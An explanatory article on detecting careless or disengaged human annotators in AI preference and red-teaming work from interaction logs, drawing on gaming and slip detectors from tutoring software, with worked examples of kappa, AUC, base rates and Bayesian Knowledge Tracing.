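# Log-based detection of careless and disengaged annotators in AI feedback work

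## How human feedback is collected and where careless work enters

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge what the models write. Some compare two answers to the same question and record which is better, which produces a preference label. Others do red teaming, in which they try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find and fix the fault. Some of this work is careless because people hurry, lose attention, or find a way to get paid without doing the task.

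Log-based detection means inferring careless work from a log, the time-stamped record of a person's actions in an interface, such as clicks, scrolling, typing, mouse position and answers. A detector is a rule or statistical model that turns a log into a judgement, or a probability, that the person was careless or cheating. Researchers who study tutoring software have built detectors for about two decades to find students who click their way to an answer without learning. For AI feedback, the question is whether researchers can tell from a log that an annotator was not really reading.

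Reading is hard to detect from logs because it produces very few actions. An annotator who studies an answer for forty seconds may leave the same log as one who spends that time looking out of the window, because in both cases the cursor may stay still until a click.

### A preference task

De Langis, Walker and colleagues logged a feedback task in unusual detail for *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025). They recruited 300 people on Prolific, a website for hiring study participants. Each person saw a prompt and two model answers side by side, with all the text blurred. Moving the mouse over a passage revealed it. The person chose the more helpful answer, picked a reason from a short list and went on to the next pair, with no way back. Each participant was paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The ten pairs held 3,000 to 3,500 words, which would take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read at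 an ordinary pace. Someone who read half of that text would earn the same $3 in less time.

The software records when the cursor enters and leaves each character. De Langis and colleagues add up the time spent on each word and discard any stay shorter than 160 milliseconds, because the cursor was probably just passing, or longer than 4 seconds, because the person's mind was probably elsewhere. They use the remaining times to estimate which words the person read and for how long.

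Most interfaces do not blur the text, and their logs are coarser. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) logged 46 workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk as they judged whether statements were true. Most of the logged data consisted of mouse movements, scrolls and clicks. The median worker's browser sent 155 batches of log data, with a range of 11 to 1,192. Some of that spread may come from people who quit early, but a hundredfold difference on one task is still a reason not to assume that a worker with little log data made little effort.

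Commercial preference work follows the same outline. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, annotators usually grade a pair on a scale, for instance five points running from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Developers often reduce the grade to a bare win for one side. They then use the wins to train a reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to score answers and whose scores steer the training of another model. A common form, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores r to the labels like this:

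P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If answer A scores one point above answer B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A careless label counts as much as a careful one unless someone removes it before training.

Developers cannot easily find careless labels afterwards. Vendors deliver labels in weekly batches under a contract that, according to Lambert, lasts about six weeks and costs about $500,000 if it is small. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that a developer pools each annotator's labels with many others', and often with AI-made data, so the developer can learn almost nothing from a disappointing model about who worked badly. Any check on individual annotators therefore has to happen while they work or soon after.

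### A red-teaming session

Red-teaming workers typically get a brief and a chat window instead of a fixed pair of texts to read. The brief might be to draw out advice that the model's rules forbid. The worker types an attempt, reads the reply, rephrases, tries a different pretext, and after some turns marks whether the attack worked and how bad the result was. Workers may be paid by the hour or by the finished task. The session log can record every message with its time, typing, pasting, deletions, the pause between a reply and the next attempt, and the final rating.

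Careless red teamers might copy attacks from the internet, submit trivial rewordings of one idea, or mark a harmless reply as a success. The success rate of their attacks is a poor guide to effort, because a session with no successful attacks may come from an idle worker or from a model that is hard to break.

Writing "stumpers", requests that a model cannot yet handle, is closely related to red teaming. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, a retail specialist, had to write requests for inventory dashboards that models would fail to fulfil. The time allowed for each task fell from 8 hours to 5 and then to 3.5. The specialist switched off the tracking software and asked two chatbots how to change the request so that they would fail, then asked another to make it sound more human.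 The log for that period is blank, although the request may still have been a good one.

### Who does the work in 2026

Developers mostly buy this labour through intermediaries. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as platforms that supply workers to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. The workers include professionals between jobs, underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evening. Mercor says it has about 30,000 professionals at work in a given week. Business Insider reported in late 2025 that contractors on one of Mercor's projects for Meta compared models and ranked their performance.

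Pay for feedback work varies widely. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 open roles across twelve kinds of work, including red teaming. Of these roles, 96% were remote, and the median advertised rate was $50 an hour. In law, medicine and finance, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform offering $300 an hour and another $24. Advertised rates overstate earnings because they leave out time spent waiting for work. Business Insider's figures for Mercor, $1.5 million a day across 30,000 contractors, come to about $50 per person per day, or one hour's pay at the median advertised rate. The 160 American data workers surveyed for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported a median of $15 an hour, but they included people who rate search results for Google and are probably a different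 population from the lawyers and bankers in the advertisements.

Much of the work is now tracked at the level of the whole computer. Mercor requires a program called Insightful on nearly every contract, whether hourly or paid by the task. According to Mercor's conduct policy, the program captures active time, a few screenshots an hour and other "activity signals". The company reviews these for long idle periods, simulated activity and forbidden use of AI. According to Insightful, the activity data is joined to the finished tasks so that Mercor can relate hours to output. Such records can show that a worker was at the keyboard with the right window open, but not which parts of a text the worker read attentively. They can also make diligent people look careless. A television writer in the 凤凰网 translation turned the tracker off while reading task instructions to look faster, so the log would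 suggest that the writer had skipped them.

Models now supply a large part of the feedback. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, against less than a cent for an AI's judgement, and says that AI feedback has become the default. According to Lambert, models have largely taken over the writing of example answers, but leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage and still need people to establish what is correct in evaluations. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the exact balance between human and AI feedback. Some studies favour sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Many workers now write ideal answers or rubrics (checklists that a model or another person uses to grade answers) instead of comparing answers.

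If people get the items that models find hard, honest annotators will take longer, hesitate more and disagree more often, which matters for detection. Each careless label will also cost more to replace.

### Five ways to get a bad label

De Langis and colleagues reproduce an item in which someone asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. Answer B suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. Answer A mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then digresses to the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. One annotator chose A. The mouse data show that this person lingered on the remark about the weapon, so skipping the text is unlikely to explain the choice. Five other annotators could also choose A, each for a different reason.

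One careless annotator could judge the pair correctly, but glances at the opening of A, where the word "interesting" echoes the question, and picks A. In the tutoring literature this is a slip, or careless error, meaning a wrong answer from someone able to give the right one.

Annotators can also game the system, which means getting credit by exploiting how the system works instead of doing the intended task. For example, an annotator might choose the left-hand answer every time after a plausible pause, or paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice.

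After reading forty pairs properly in one evening, a tired annotator can go over the next one without taking it in, even though their intentions haven't changed.

The annotator who lacks the skill reads every word but has never heard of teriyaki or Cajun seasoning, so they think mayonnaise is the only real suggestion. The problem is presumably worse in harder subjects than beef patties, such as law or medicine. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

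The last annotator genuinely prefers answer A, which names things that people do put in patties and offers more recipes, whereas B mostly answers the question with another question. Most readers would probably disagree.

Disengagement, meaning a lack of effort or attention, describes careless annotators, those who game the task and, to some degree, tired ones. The other two kinds of annotator would leave logs that look like a conscientious reader's, so a detector based on reading behaviour has little chance of finding either kind or telling them apart.

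### Which labels to remove

Liu and colleagues offer a simple model of what a developer loses or keeps by filtering. An annotator treats a pair carefully with probability η, and the label is then a draw from the population's preferences. Otherwise the label is a coin flip. The case for filtering out carelessness and gaming is that, in this model, a coin flip carries no information about the pair, so removing it loses only the money already spent on it.

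Treating careless choices as coin flips understates the harm from gaming, though. An annotator who always picks the longer answer creates a consistent pattern that a reward model can learn. De Langis and colleagues show the two answers in random left-right order, which turns a habit of always picking the left answer into noise but doesn't affect a habit of always picking the longer one.

Labels made by tired annotators should also be removed, but the annotators should be kept, and shorter sessions would probably help more than a ban. Annotators who lack skill need training or different tasks. Honest disagreement should stay in the data, because deleting it replaces the preferences of the population with those of the majority or of whoever wrote the filter.

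The trouble is that disagreement and carelessness can look alike in the labels themselves. Suppose a company checks an annotator against an expert. In the model of Liu and colleagues, with p and q as the chances that a careful annotator and the expert respectively prefer answer A, the two agree with probability

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

On a clear pair, with p and q both at 0.95, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert about 90% of the time. On a close pair, with both at 0.6, that falls to 52%. Someone flipping a coin agrees 50% of the time on either pair. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four public datasets even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 inspected labels per annotator. Each inspected label requires an expert judgement, so a company that can pay for that many could have the experts do the labelling instead.

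They propose instead to show annotators some pairs twice. If η is the share of pairs judged with care and δ/2 is the chance that a careful annotator changes the label, the two labels match with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2. This avoids relying on an expert's taste, but a mismatch can still come from either carelessness or a wavering preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Under the formula, that figure fits people who took care over every pair but often changed their minds, and it fits equally well people with stable preferences who flipped a coin on 64% of the pairs. The researchers found weak preferences especially inconsistent and kept only the strong ones for testing their models, which suggests that wavering explains a good part of the inconsistency. The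 labels alone cannot show how much was due to carelessness, but a log of how people read the answers might.

### Checks and measures

Researchers usually check individual workers with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed in with the others. Preferences have no right answer, so researchers attach a factual question to the pair being compared. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements inside chatbot answers, required annotators to say which version placed the advertisement earlier and then submit its text. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists gold questions and agreement between annotators as the standard ways to estimate reliability. Large projects combine several checks. *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, used a crowd of 400 with three judgements per item, gold questions, expert spot checks and a filter on completion time, which is a crude log-based detector.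 For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators explained their choices, an AI model flagged weak explanations, and a person reviewed the annotators with many flags before removing anyone.

Researchers test a detector by comparing its output with another judgement of the same behaviour, often a human observer's. Raw agreement is misleading because some of it happens by chance. Suppose an observer and a detector each review the same 100 stretches of log and mark 20 as careless, with 12 marked by both. Neither marks 72 of the stretches, so they agree on 84%. If each had marked 20% at random, they would agree on about 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and in this example it is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A detector that never flagged anything would agree with the observer on 80% of the stretches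 but have a kappa of 0.

Many detectors output a probability rather than a yes-or-no label. Researchers evaluate these detectors by AUC, which some papers write as A'. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0.8 means the detector ranks four out of five such pairs correctly.

A detector with a fairly good AUC can still be wrong about most of the annotators it flags, because AUC does not account for the base rate, the share of annotators who are actually careless. If 50 of 1,000 annotators are careless, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 40 people correctly and 95 wrongly. About 70% of those flagged did nothing wrong.

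All these figures assume that the observer's judgement, or whatever other standard is treated as the truth, reflects carelessness. That assumption concerns construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. De Langis and colleagues measured word coverage, the share of words on which the cursor rested for at least 160 milliseconds, and excluded the 1.9% of trials in which it fell below 10%. Low coverage can mean careless reading, but they note that it can also mean that the choice was easy, because one answer was plainly worse after a line or two, or that the person moved on to the next pair by accident.

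## Detecting gaming in tutoring logs

Tutoring software produces a much fuller log than a reading task, because a student has to type or click at every step of a problem. Researchers built many of the first gaming detectors for the Cognitive Tutors, a family of school mathematics programs that Carnegie Learning now calls MATHia.

### How the tutor works

The program splits each problem into steps and links each step to a skill, such as finding a rate in a word problem. Levin, Baker and colleagues report in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* that students get feedback on each answer as they work. If a wrong answer matches a common misconception, which the developers call a bug, the program also displays a message about that mistake. Students can ask for hints at any step. The first hint usually restates the goal, later hints add detail, and the last hint gives the answer.

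The program estimates the probability that the student knows each skill. Right answers raise the estimate and wrong ones lower it. The program counts a skill as mastered when the estimate reaches 0.95, and a student who has mastered every skill in a topic moves on to the next.

A student can therefore finish a problem without understanding it, by trying answers until the program accepts one or by asking for hints until the answer appears. The skill estimate discourages this somewhat, since wrong first attempts keep it low and can lead to more problems of the same kind. But a student who just wants to finish the current problem may not care.

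### What gaming looks like

In *Gaming the System*, a retrospective on this research, Baker traces the first report of the behaviour to 1973, when students worked with a computer through a teletype machine. A high-school student later called it "sleazing". That word was too rude for most journals, so Baker held a contest for a better name. Desney Tan, later a researcher at Microsoft, won with "gaming the system".

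Students game a tutor mostly in two ways. Some ask for help quickly and repeatedly until they reach the hint that contains the answer. Others guess systematically, for instance by typing 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepts one, or clicking every box in a multiple-choice question. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues distinguish gaming from cheating because the student uses a loophole without breaking a rule.

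They also measured how common gaming was. Two observers watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, during a short unit on scatterplots. They went through each class in an order set beforehand, watching each student for 20 seconds while appearing to look at someone else. They recorded gaming when they saw several rapid, systematic wrong answers or help requests within the 20 seconds. Across 563 observations, gaming took up about 3% of students' time, and the observers saw 17 of the 70 students do it at least once.

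Students who gamed more did worse on a test after the lesson, with a correlation of −0.38. Chatting off-task took up 11% of the time, far more than gaming, but had a weaker correlation of −0.19, which could be chance. Staring into space had almost no correlation. The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on average, against 78% for the 53 who never gamed. The eight had also known less at the start, so Baker and colleagues compared them with 24 non-gamers who had scored just as low before the lesson, and who averaged 68% after it. That gap is large, but with only eight heavy gamers it could be chance (p = 0.10). According to the review in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), later studies have repeatedly found that students who game more learn less and get lower grades.

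### From the log to coded clips

A detector needs labelled examples, so people have to decide which stretches of behaviour count as gaming. Classroom observers can do this, as in the scatterplot study, but they have to visit schools and can watch only one student at a time. Most later projects use text replays, in which a coder reads a stretch of the log as text.

Researchers begin by cutting the log into clips. Levin and colleagues ended a clip after 20 seconds or eight actions, whichever came later. In *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, Paquette, Baker and colleagues required at least five actions and at least 20 seconds. Both rules ensure that the coder sees several actions, which matters because a coder can tell little about what a student is doing from one fast wrong answer.

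For each action in the clip, the coder sees the time since the clip began, the problem and step, what the student typed, the skill involved and the program's response. The coder then marks the whole clip as gaming or not gaming. Baker and Adriana de Carvalho described this use of text replays in 2008 and estimated that it was about 40 times faster than classroom observation, because coders can work through old logs whenever they like. The coder cannot see the student, so someone who types three quick answers while a neighbour whispers suggestions would probably look like a guesser.

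Coders agree moderately well on what counts as gaming. Two coders working for Levin and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.62 on 60 clips, just above the 0.6 that researchers in this field usually require for behaviour that is hard to define. One of them then coded the remaining clips alone. In a chemistry tutor, Zhang and colleagues reached 0.86 on 100 clips after two researchers had discussed which patterns to look for.

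Gaming is rare in ordinary school use. Levin and colleagues found it in 5.5% of clips from 2005 and in 31 of 594 clips (5.2%) from 2021. Paquette and colleagues used 10,397 clips from 59 students who worked with the algebra tutor for a whole school year, and an expert coder marked 708 of the clips (6.8%) as gaming. The chemistry study had a much higher rate, 39 of 117 clips (33%), but these came from only ten university students. Anyone who reuses a detector in a new setting therefore needs to check the base rate there before deciding how much to trust its flags.

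### From clips to numbers

The following four actions are an invented excerpt from a clip. In the problem, a customer uses 6 gigabytes on a phone plan that costs $15 a month plus $4 per gigabyte.

| Action | Seconds taken | Step | Entry | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Monthly fee | 15 | Right |
| 2 | 14 | Cost of the data | 19 | Wrong |
| 3 | 2 | Total bill | 19 | Wrong |
| 4 | 15 | Cost of the data | 24 | Right |

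A statistical model cannot use this text directly, so researchers first compute features, which are numbers that describe each action and what led up to it. Levin and colleagues used 17 features in four groups.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Response to the action (5) | Right answer; error that matches a known misconception; any other error; first hint; deeper hint |
| Estimated knowledge (2) | Probability that the student knows the skill; the same probability, but only on a first attempt at the step |
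| Speed (3) | Seconds taken; seconds compared with the average for that step; the sum of those comparisons over the last three or five actions |
| History (7) | Wrong answers so far on this step; share of past problems with an error on this step; past errors and help requests on this skill; attempts at this step in the current problem; help requests in the last eight actions; errors in the last five; how many of the last five were on the same step |

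Clips vary in length, but a model needs the same set of numbers for each one. Levin and colleagues therefore summarised every feature over the clip in nine ways: the count, mean, standard deviation, minimum, 25th percentile, median, 75th percentile, maximum and sum. With 17 features, that makes 153 numbers per clip. In the invented excerpt, the mean time per action is 10.75 seconds, which looks unhurried, but the minimum of 2 seconds still reveals the one suspicious action.

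Comparing a student's response time with the average for the step is useful because some steps take longer than others. Two seconds is plenty of time to copy a number from the question, but hardly enough to work out a bill.

None of the 17 features describes what the student typed, so they omit the repeated 19 in the excerpt, which a coder would notice immediately. A coder would also immediately see the difference between a student who types 1, 2, 3, 4 and one who makes four unrelated mistakes at the same speed, but the features don't record it.

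### Learned detectors

Baker and colleagues built the early learned detectors from classroom observations, which give the share of time each student spent gaming but don't label individual clicks. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues therefore used a model that predicts whether each action is gaming, adds up the predictions for each student, and compares the resulting share of gaming with what the observers recorded. The model starts from 26 features of an action, including how long it took, what kind of box or menu the student used, and how many errors the student had previously made on the skill. The fitting procedure selects terms from these features, their squares and their combinations.

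In the scatterplot lesson, the features most closely tied to gaming were several quick actions in a row, a high error rate on skills that involved pop-up menus, and quick actions on steps that needed a number. The model distinguished students who gamed in a way associated with poor learning from students whom the observers never saw gaming, with an AUC of 0.85. This AUC is for ranking students, which is easier than ranking single clips because a student's total draws on many actions and some of the errors cancel out.

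Text replays made detectors easier to fit because every clip had its own label. Baker and de Carvalho's 2008 detector was a decision tree, which sorts clips using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the student made more than a certain number of errors. Levin and colleagues later fitted a nearly equivalent model to the same data, along with newer methods such as random forests, which combine the results of many trees.

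Because gaming is rare, a model could learn never to predict it. Levin and colleagues prevented this by creating artificial gaming clips, similar to the real ones, until half of the training data was gaming. They did not change the test data, so the results reflect the real base rate.

They also kept each student's clips together when splitting the data. They trained the model on three quarters of the students, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every student had been in a test group. According to Baker, if a student's actions appear in both the training and the test data, the test only shows that the model works on new actions by students it was trained on. The equivalent for a detector of careless annotators would be to test it on people who supplied none of the training data.

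On unseen students from the 2005 data, the decision tree had an AUC of 0.74 and the random forest 0.78. But when Levin and colleagues applied the newer methods to logs from 16 years later, they did much worse than the tree.

### An expert's rules

Paquette and colleagues instead studied how an expert recognises gaming. They worked with the coder who had labelled the 10,397 algebra clips, coding clips alongside this person, listening to them think aloud, and interviewing them about their reasoning. The coder interpreted individual actions, for instance as guesses, while also looking for suspicious combinations of actions.

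The researchers listed 19 interpretations that the coder regularly relied on. One is that a short pause before an answer suggests a guess, and another is that a student has entered a similar answer twice in a row. The researchers then combined the interpretations into 13 patterns, each two to four actions long. If any pattern occurs in a clip, the model labels the whole clip as gaming.

One pattern applies to the invented phone-plan excerpt. In plain words, it is:

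wrong answer → quick guess, same answer as before, on a different step, also wrong

Action 1 is right, so the pattern cannot start there. Action 2 is wrong, so it can be the first half. Action 3 meets all four conditions for the second half. It came after 2 seconds, which is short enough to suggest a guess, the entry is 19 again, the step has changed from the cost of the data to the total bill, and the answer is wrong. The model therefore labels the clip as gaming. Action 4 does not change the label, although the student spent 15 seconds on it and got it right.

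If the student had spent 20 seconds on action 3, it would probably not count as a guess, and the pattern would not match. The pattern also would not match if 19 had been the right total. This makes sense because students sometimes type a correct answer into the wrong box and then move it.

The rules use information that the 17 features leave out, such as whether two entries match. They are also easier to explain to a teacher or a student, who can look at the actions that matched a pattern and disagree with the result. But a rule gives only a yes or a no, so a clip that just misses all 13 patterns gets the same result as a clip with nothing suspicious in it.

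Paquette and colleagues tested the rules on a quarter of the clips, which they had set aside while studying the coder. The rules reached a kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for an earlier learned detector for the same tutor. The researchers then built three hybrid models. For the first, a program generated many new patterns from the expert's interpretations and kept those that best predicted the labels. The second counted how often each kind of action or interpretation occurred in a clip, and the third combined the two.

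Because kappas this low are hard to picture, the last column of the table converts them into numbers of clips. It assumes a set of 1,000 clips, of which the expert and the detector each flag 68 as gaming.

| Detector | Kappa | AUC | Flagged clips that the expert also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier learned detector | 0.24 | not given | 20 of 68 |
| Expert's 13 patterns | 0.33 | none (yes or no only) | 26 of 68 |
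| Hybrid using counts | 0.33 | 0.88 | 26 of 68 |
| Hybrid using new patterns | 0.48 | 0.77 | 35 of 68 |
| Hybrid using both | 0.46 | 0.90 | 34 of 68 |

Even the best of these detectors would disagree with the expert on about half of the clips it flags. Two human coders with a kappa of 0.62 would agree on about 44 of the 68, so part of the shortfall arises because gaming is hard to define. The labels are also one expert's judgement, and a model trained on them will learn that expert's mistakes.

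Choosing a detector by a single number is also risky, as the hybrids' results show. The hybrid with new patterns is better at yes-or-no decisions, while the one with counts is better at ranking clips. Paquette and colleagues attribute this to the features: patterns capture sequences well, but each is either present or absent, so they produce few gradations. A tutor that interrupts students needs good yes-or-no decisions, but a researcher who wants to know which lessons provoke the most gaming can use the probabilities without flagging anybody.

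### Harmful and harmless gaming

Some students game without learning any less, so Baker and colleagues separated gaming associated with poor learning from gaming that was not. The difference probably depends on what the student already knows. A student who can already work out a phone bill loses little by guessing through a tedious step, but one who can't misses a chance to learn. Consistent with this, one of the main signs of harmful gaming in a geometry lesson was a run of help requests on skills the student usually got wrong.

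The researchers trained their detector to identify only the students who gamed harmfully. In the original lesson and classes, it distinguished them from students who gamed harmlessly with an AUC of 0.96. This focus is useful for deciding whom to help, but it makes the detector poor evidence that gaming causes bad results, because those results helped determine who counted as a harmful gamer.

However, gaming isn't always harmful for students with low knowledge. *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations* (Huang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which behaviour that looked like gaming helped struggling students. Some skipped through the hints to reach the answer and then studied it as a worked example. In another study, students who knew little about a step learned more by trying several wrong answers than by asking for help.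 When Huang and colleagues applied the 13 patterns to experiments with an algebra tutor, the detected gaming had no overall association with learning, but for a large proportion of students it was associated with learning more.

Huang and colleagues think the labels are partly to blame. Coders see a short clip from one student. They don't see how other students behave on the same step, what this student knew beforehand, or whether the student got similar steps right later. Several quick wrong choices from a drop-down menu may look like gaming, but if most students do the same and then improve, the cause is more likely to be the menu than the student. Coders can agree closely and still be wrong, because both may lack the same information.

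Poorly designed lessons seem to provoke gaming. Huang and colleagues cite an analysis of 22 algebra lessons in which features such as abstract hints and unclear presentation explained 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as any earlier study had explained with differences between students. But they also cite a study by Muldner and colleagues in which students accounted for 50% of the variation and problems for 19%. Both probably matter, and the balance may depend on how much the lessons differ in quality. A high rate of gaming is therefore a reason to inspect the task as well as the person.

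Gaming can involve some thought. Zhang and colleagues asked ten university students to talk aloud while they used a chemistry tutor, and compared what they said during gaming and non-gaming clips. During gaming, students often said more at a time. They were also more likely to talk through information or notice an error, and less likely to plan. This suggests they were reacting to the tutor's feedback instead of thinking ahead.

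The study had only ten volunteers, and a researcher prompted them whenever they were silent for more than five seconds, which may have kept them thinking. Baker reports that students in a colleague's laboratory stopped gaming when told to, whereas students in classrooms usually started again as soon as the teacher walked away. Still, the result is a reason to treat a gaming detector as a measure of what people do with the software, not of how hard they are thinking.

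### What the method needs

Nine of the 17 features that Levin and colleagues used to detect gaming depend on the program being able to mark an answer right or wrong, including the two based on estimated knowledge. The pattern in the phone-plan example also depends on this, because it requires two wrong answers. Three more features depend on hints. Preference labelling usually has neither checkable answers nor hints. Without them, only five features remain, three for speed and two that count repeated attempts at a step.

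Gaming detectors also depend on instant feedback that people can exploit. Typing 1, 2, 3, 4 only makes sense if the program responds to each number, and those responses produce the long, recognisable sequence in the log. An annotator who picks an answer carelessly usually gets no response and has no reason to try again, so the log contains a single click.

Judging whether an action is unusual requires repeated steps. A tutor gives the same kind of step to many students, so a student's time can be compared with the average. It also gives each student several steps on the same skill, so an action can be compared with that student's history. If every annotator sees different pairs of answers, neither comparison works without adjusting for the length and difficulty of each pair.

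Finally, people have to code the clips, and the behaviour has to be visible enough in the log for them to agree on it. At the 5.2% base rate in the 2021 data, a team would have to read nearly 6,000 clips to find 300 examples of gaming.

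## Separating careless errors from ignorance

A student who games tutoring software usually leaves a run of suspicious actions in the log, but a careless error can be a single wrong answer that looks just like one made from ignorance. To call an error careless, a researcher needs evidence that the student could have answered correctly.

In research published in 1982, M. A. Clements gave 50 sixth-graders the same mathematics test on two successive days, then interviewed them about questions they had got right on one day and wrong on the other. Clements counted an error as careless if the student could now solve the question without help. About a fifth of the errors were careless by this standard. Interviewing every student who uses tutoring software is impractical, so later researchers tried to work out from the log whether the student knew the skill.

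### Estimating what a student knows

The Cognitive Tutors' skill estimates come from Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which Corbett and Anderson described in *Knowledge tracing* (1994). It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it has four parameters for each skill.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Initial knowledge (L₀) | Probability that a student knows the skill before the first question |
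| Learning (T) | Probability that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it at a given question |
| Guess (G) | Probability of a right answer from a student who doesn't know the skill |
| Slip (S) | Probability of a wrong answer from a student who does |

The estimate, L, starts at L₀. After each answer, the program revises it using Bayes' rule:

after a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

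after a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill:

next L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The lecture slides *Knowledge Inference* include one student's answers to five questions on similar figures, a geometry skill. The parameters were G = 0.299, S = 0.1 and T = 0.067.

| Answer | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.56 | 0.21 |
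| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Wrong | 0.12 | 0.09 |

For the first answer, the probability that the student knew the skill and slipped is 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.056. The probability that the student didn't know it and failed to guess is 0.44 × 0.701 = 0.308. The wrong answer therefore lowers the estimate to 0.056 / 0.364 = 0.15, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.21. The one right answer doesn't help the student much, because students who don't know this skill guess correctly 30% of the time.

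Other causes of wrong answers can distort the estimate. According to *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, the method's predictions were equally accurate on average for stronger and weaker readers, but reading level biased its estimates for some individual skills. A student who can do the mathematics but struggles with a question's wording may appear not to know the skill.

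The slip parameter is also the same for every student and every moment. A value of 10% would mean that students who know a skill still get it wrong 10% of the time, but it wouldn't identify which errors were slips.

### Judging an error by the next two answers

In 2008, Baker, Corbett and Aleven published the contextual slip model, a way to judge individual errors. It uses the student's next two answers on the same skill. If both are right, the student probably already knew the skill and the error was probably a slip. If both are wrong, the student probably didn't know it. Their later *Erratum* corrects a typo in three of the formulas.

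Suppose the estimated probability that a student knows the skill is 0.8, G is 0.2, S is 0.1, and the student learns nothing between questions. The student makes an error and then gets two questions right. The probability that the student knows the skill and answers both correctly is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. The probability that the student doesn't know it and guesses both correctly is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The probability that the error was a slip is therefore 0.648 / (0.648 + 0.008), or about 0.99.

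If the next two answers are wrong, the corresponding figures are 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128, so the slip probability is about 0.06. If one is right and the other wrong, the slip probability is 0.69.

This calculation leaves out the error itself, which is also evidence that the student didn't know the skill. If the estimate was 0.8 before the error, the update formula lowers it to 0.33. Starting from 0.33, the slip probability is 0.91 after two right answers and less than 0.01 after two wrong ones. After one right and one wrong answer, it is 0.22, compared with 0.69 when starting from 0.8, so the choice of starting estimate can decide whether an ambiguous error counts as careless.

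A student may also have lacked the skill when they made the error and learned it immediately afterwards, because tutors respond to errors with feedback and hints. If students have a 10% chance of learning the skill after each question, the 0.99 in the example falls to about 0.96, and it would fall further with a more effective tutor.

Partial knowledge is a more serious problem, because the model assumes that students either know a skill or don't. Suppose a student thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4, but then correctly says that 0.7 is larger than 0.4 and 0.9 is larger than 0.2. The model would probably classify the error as a slip, although the student would repeat it if asked again. *Knowledge Inference* gives both carelessness and this kind of shallow learning as possible explanations for high slip estimates.

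### Predicting slips from behaviour

A tutor can't wait for two more answers before responding to a careless error. Researchers therefore train another model to predict the slip probabilities from what the log contains up to the moment of the error. Its inputs are features of speed and past errors, similar to those in gaming detectors. Only the training labels require future answers.

The trained models reproduce the labels well. In one version for the scatterplot tutor, the predicted and original slip probabilities had a correlation of 0.89 for students held out of training. But the labels come from a formula, and no observer judged whether the students were being careless. Gaming detectors are at least checked against the judgments of a person who has read the log. The high correlation only shows that the trained model closely approximates the formula, including its mistakes.

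Speed is also hard to interpret. In *Understanding Student Effort Using Response-Time Propensities During Problem Solving*, Borchers, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the usual pace of 794 students in six American schools, adjusting for the difficulty of the skills they practised. Among students who were already good at algebra, those who worked more slowly improved more with each step they completed. Among weaker students, a slower pace was either barely related to improvement or associated with less of it. The researchers suggest that slow, proficient students are thinking the problem through, while slow, weaker students may be stuck or idle. If they are right, a detector that treats every slow answer as careful will misclassify many weaker students.

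Slip estimates have had mixed success in predicting how students will do later. According to *Knowledge Inference*, replacing fixed guess and slip parameters with contextual estimates greatly improved predictions of students' next answers in tutors for middle-school mathematics, algebra and geometry, but made them much worse in a genetics tutor and in ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform. Students with higher average slip estimates were also less likely to go to college, once researchers controlled for knowledge. The estimates therefore seem to reflect something important besides knowledge, but it could as easily be shallow learning as carelessness.

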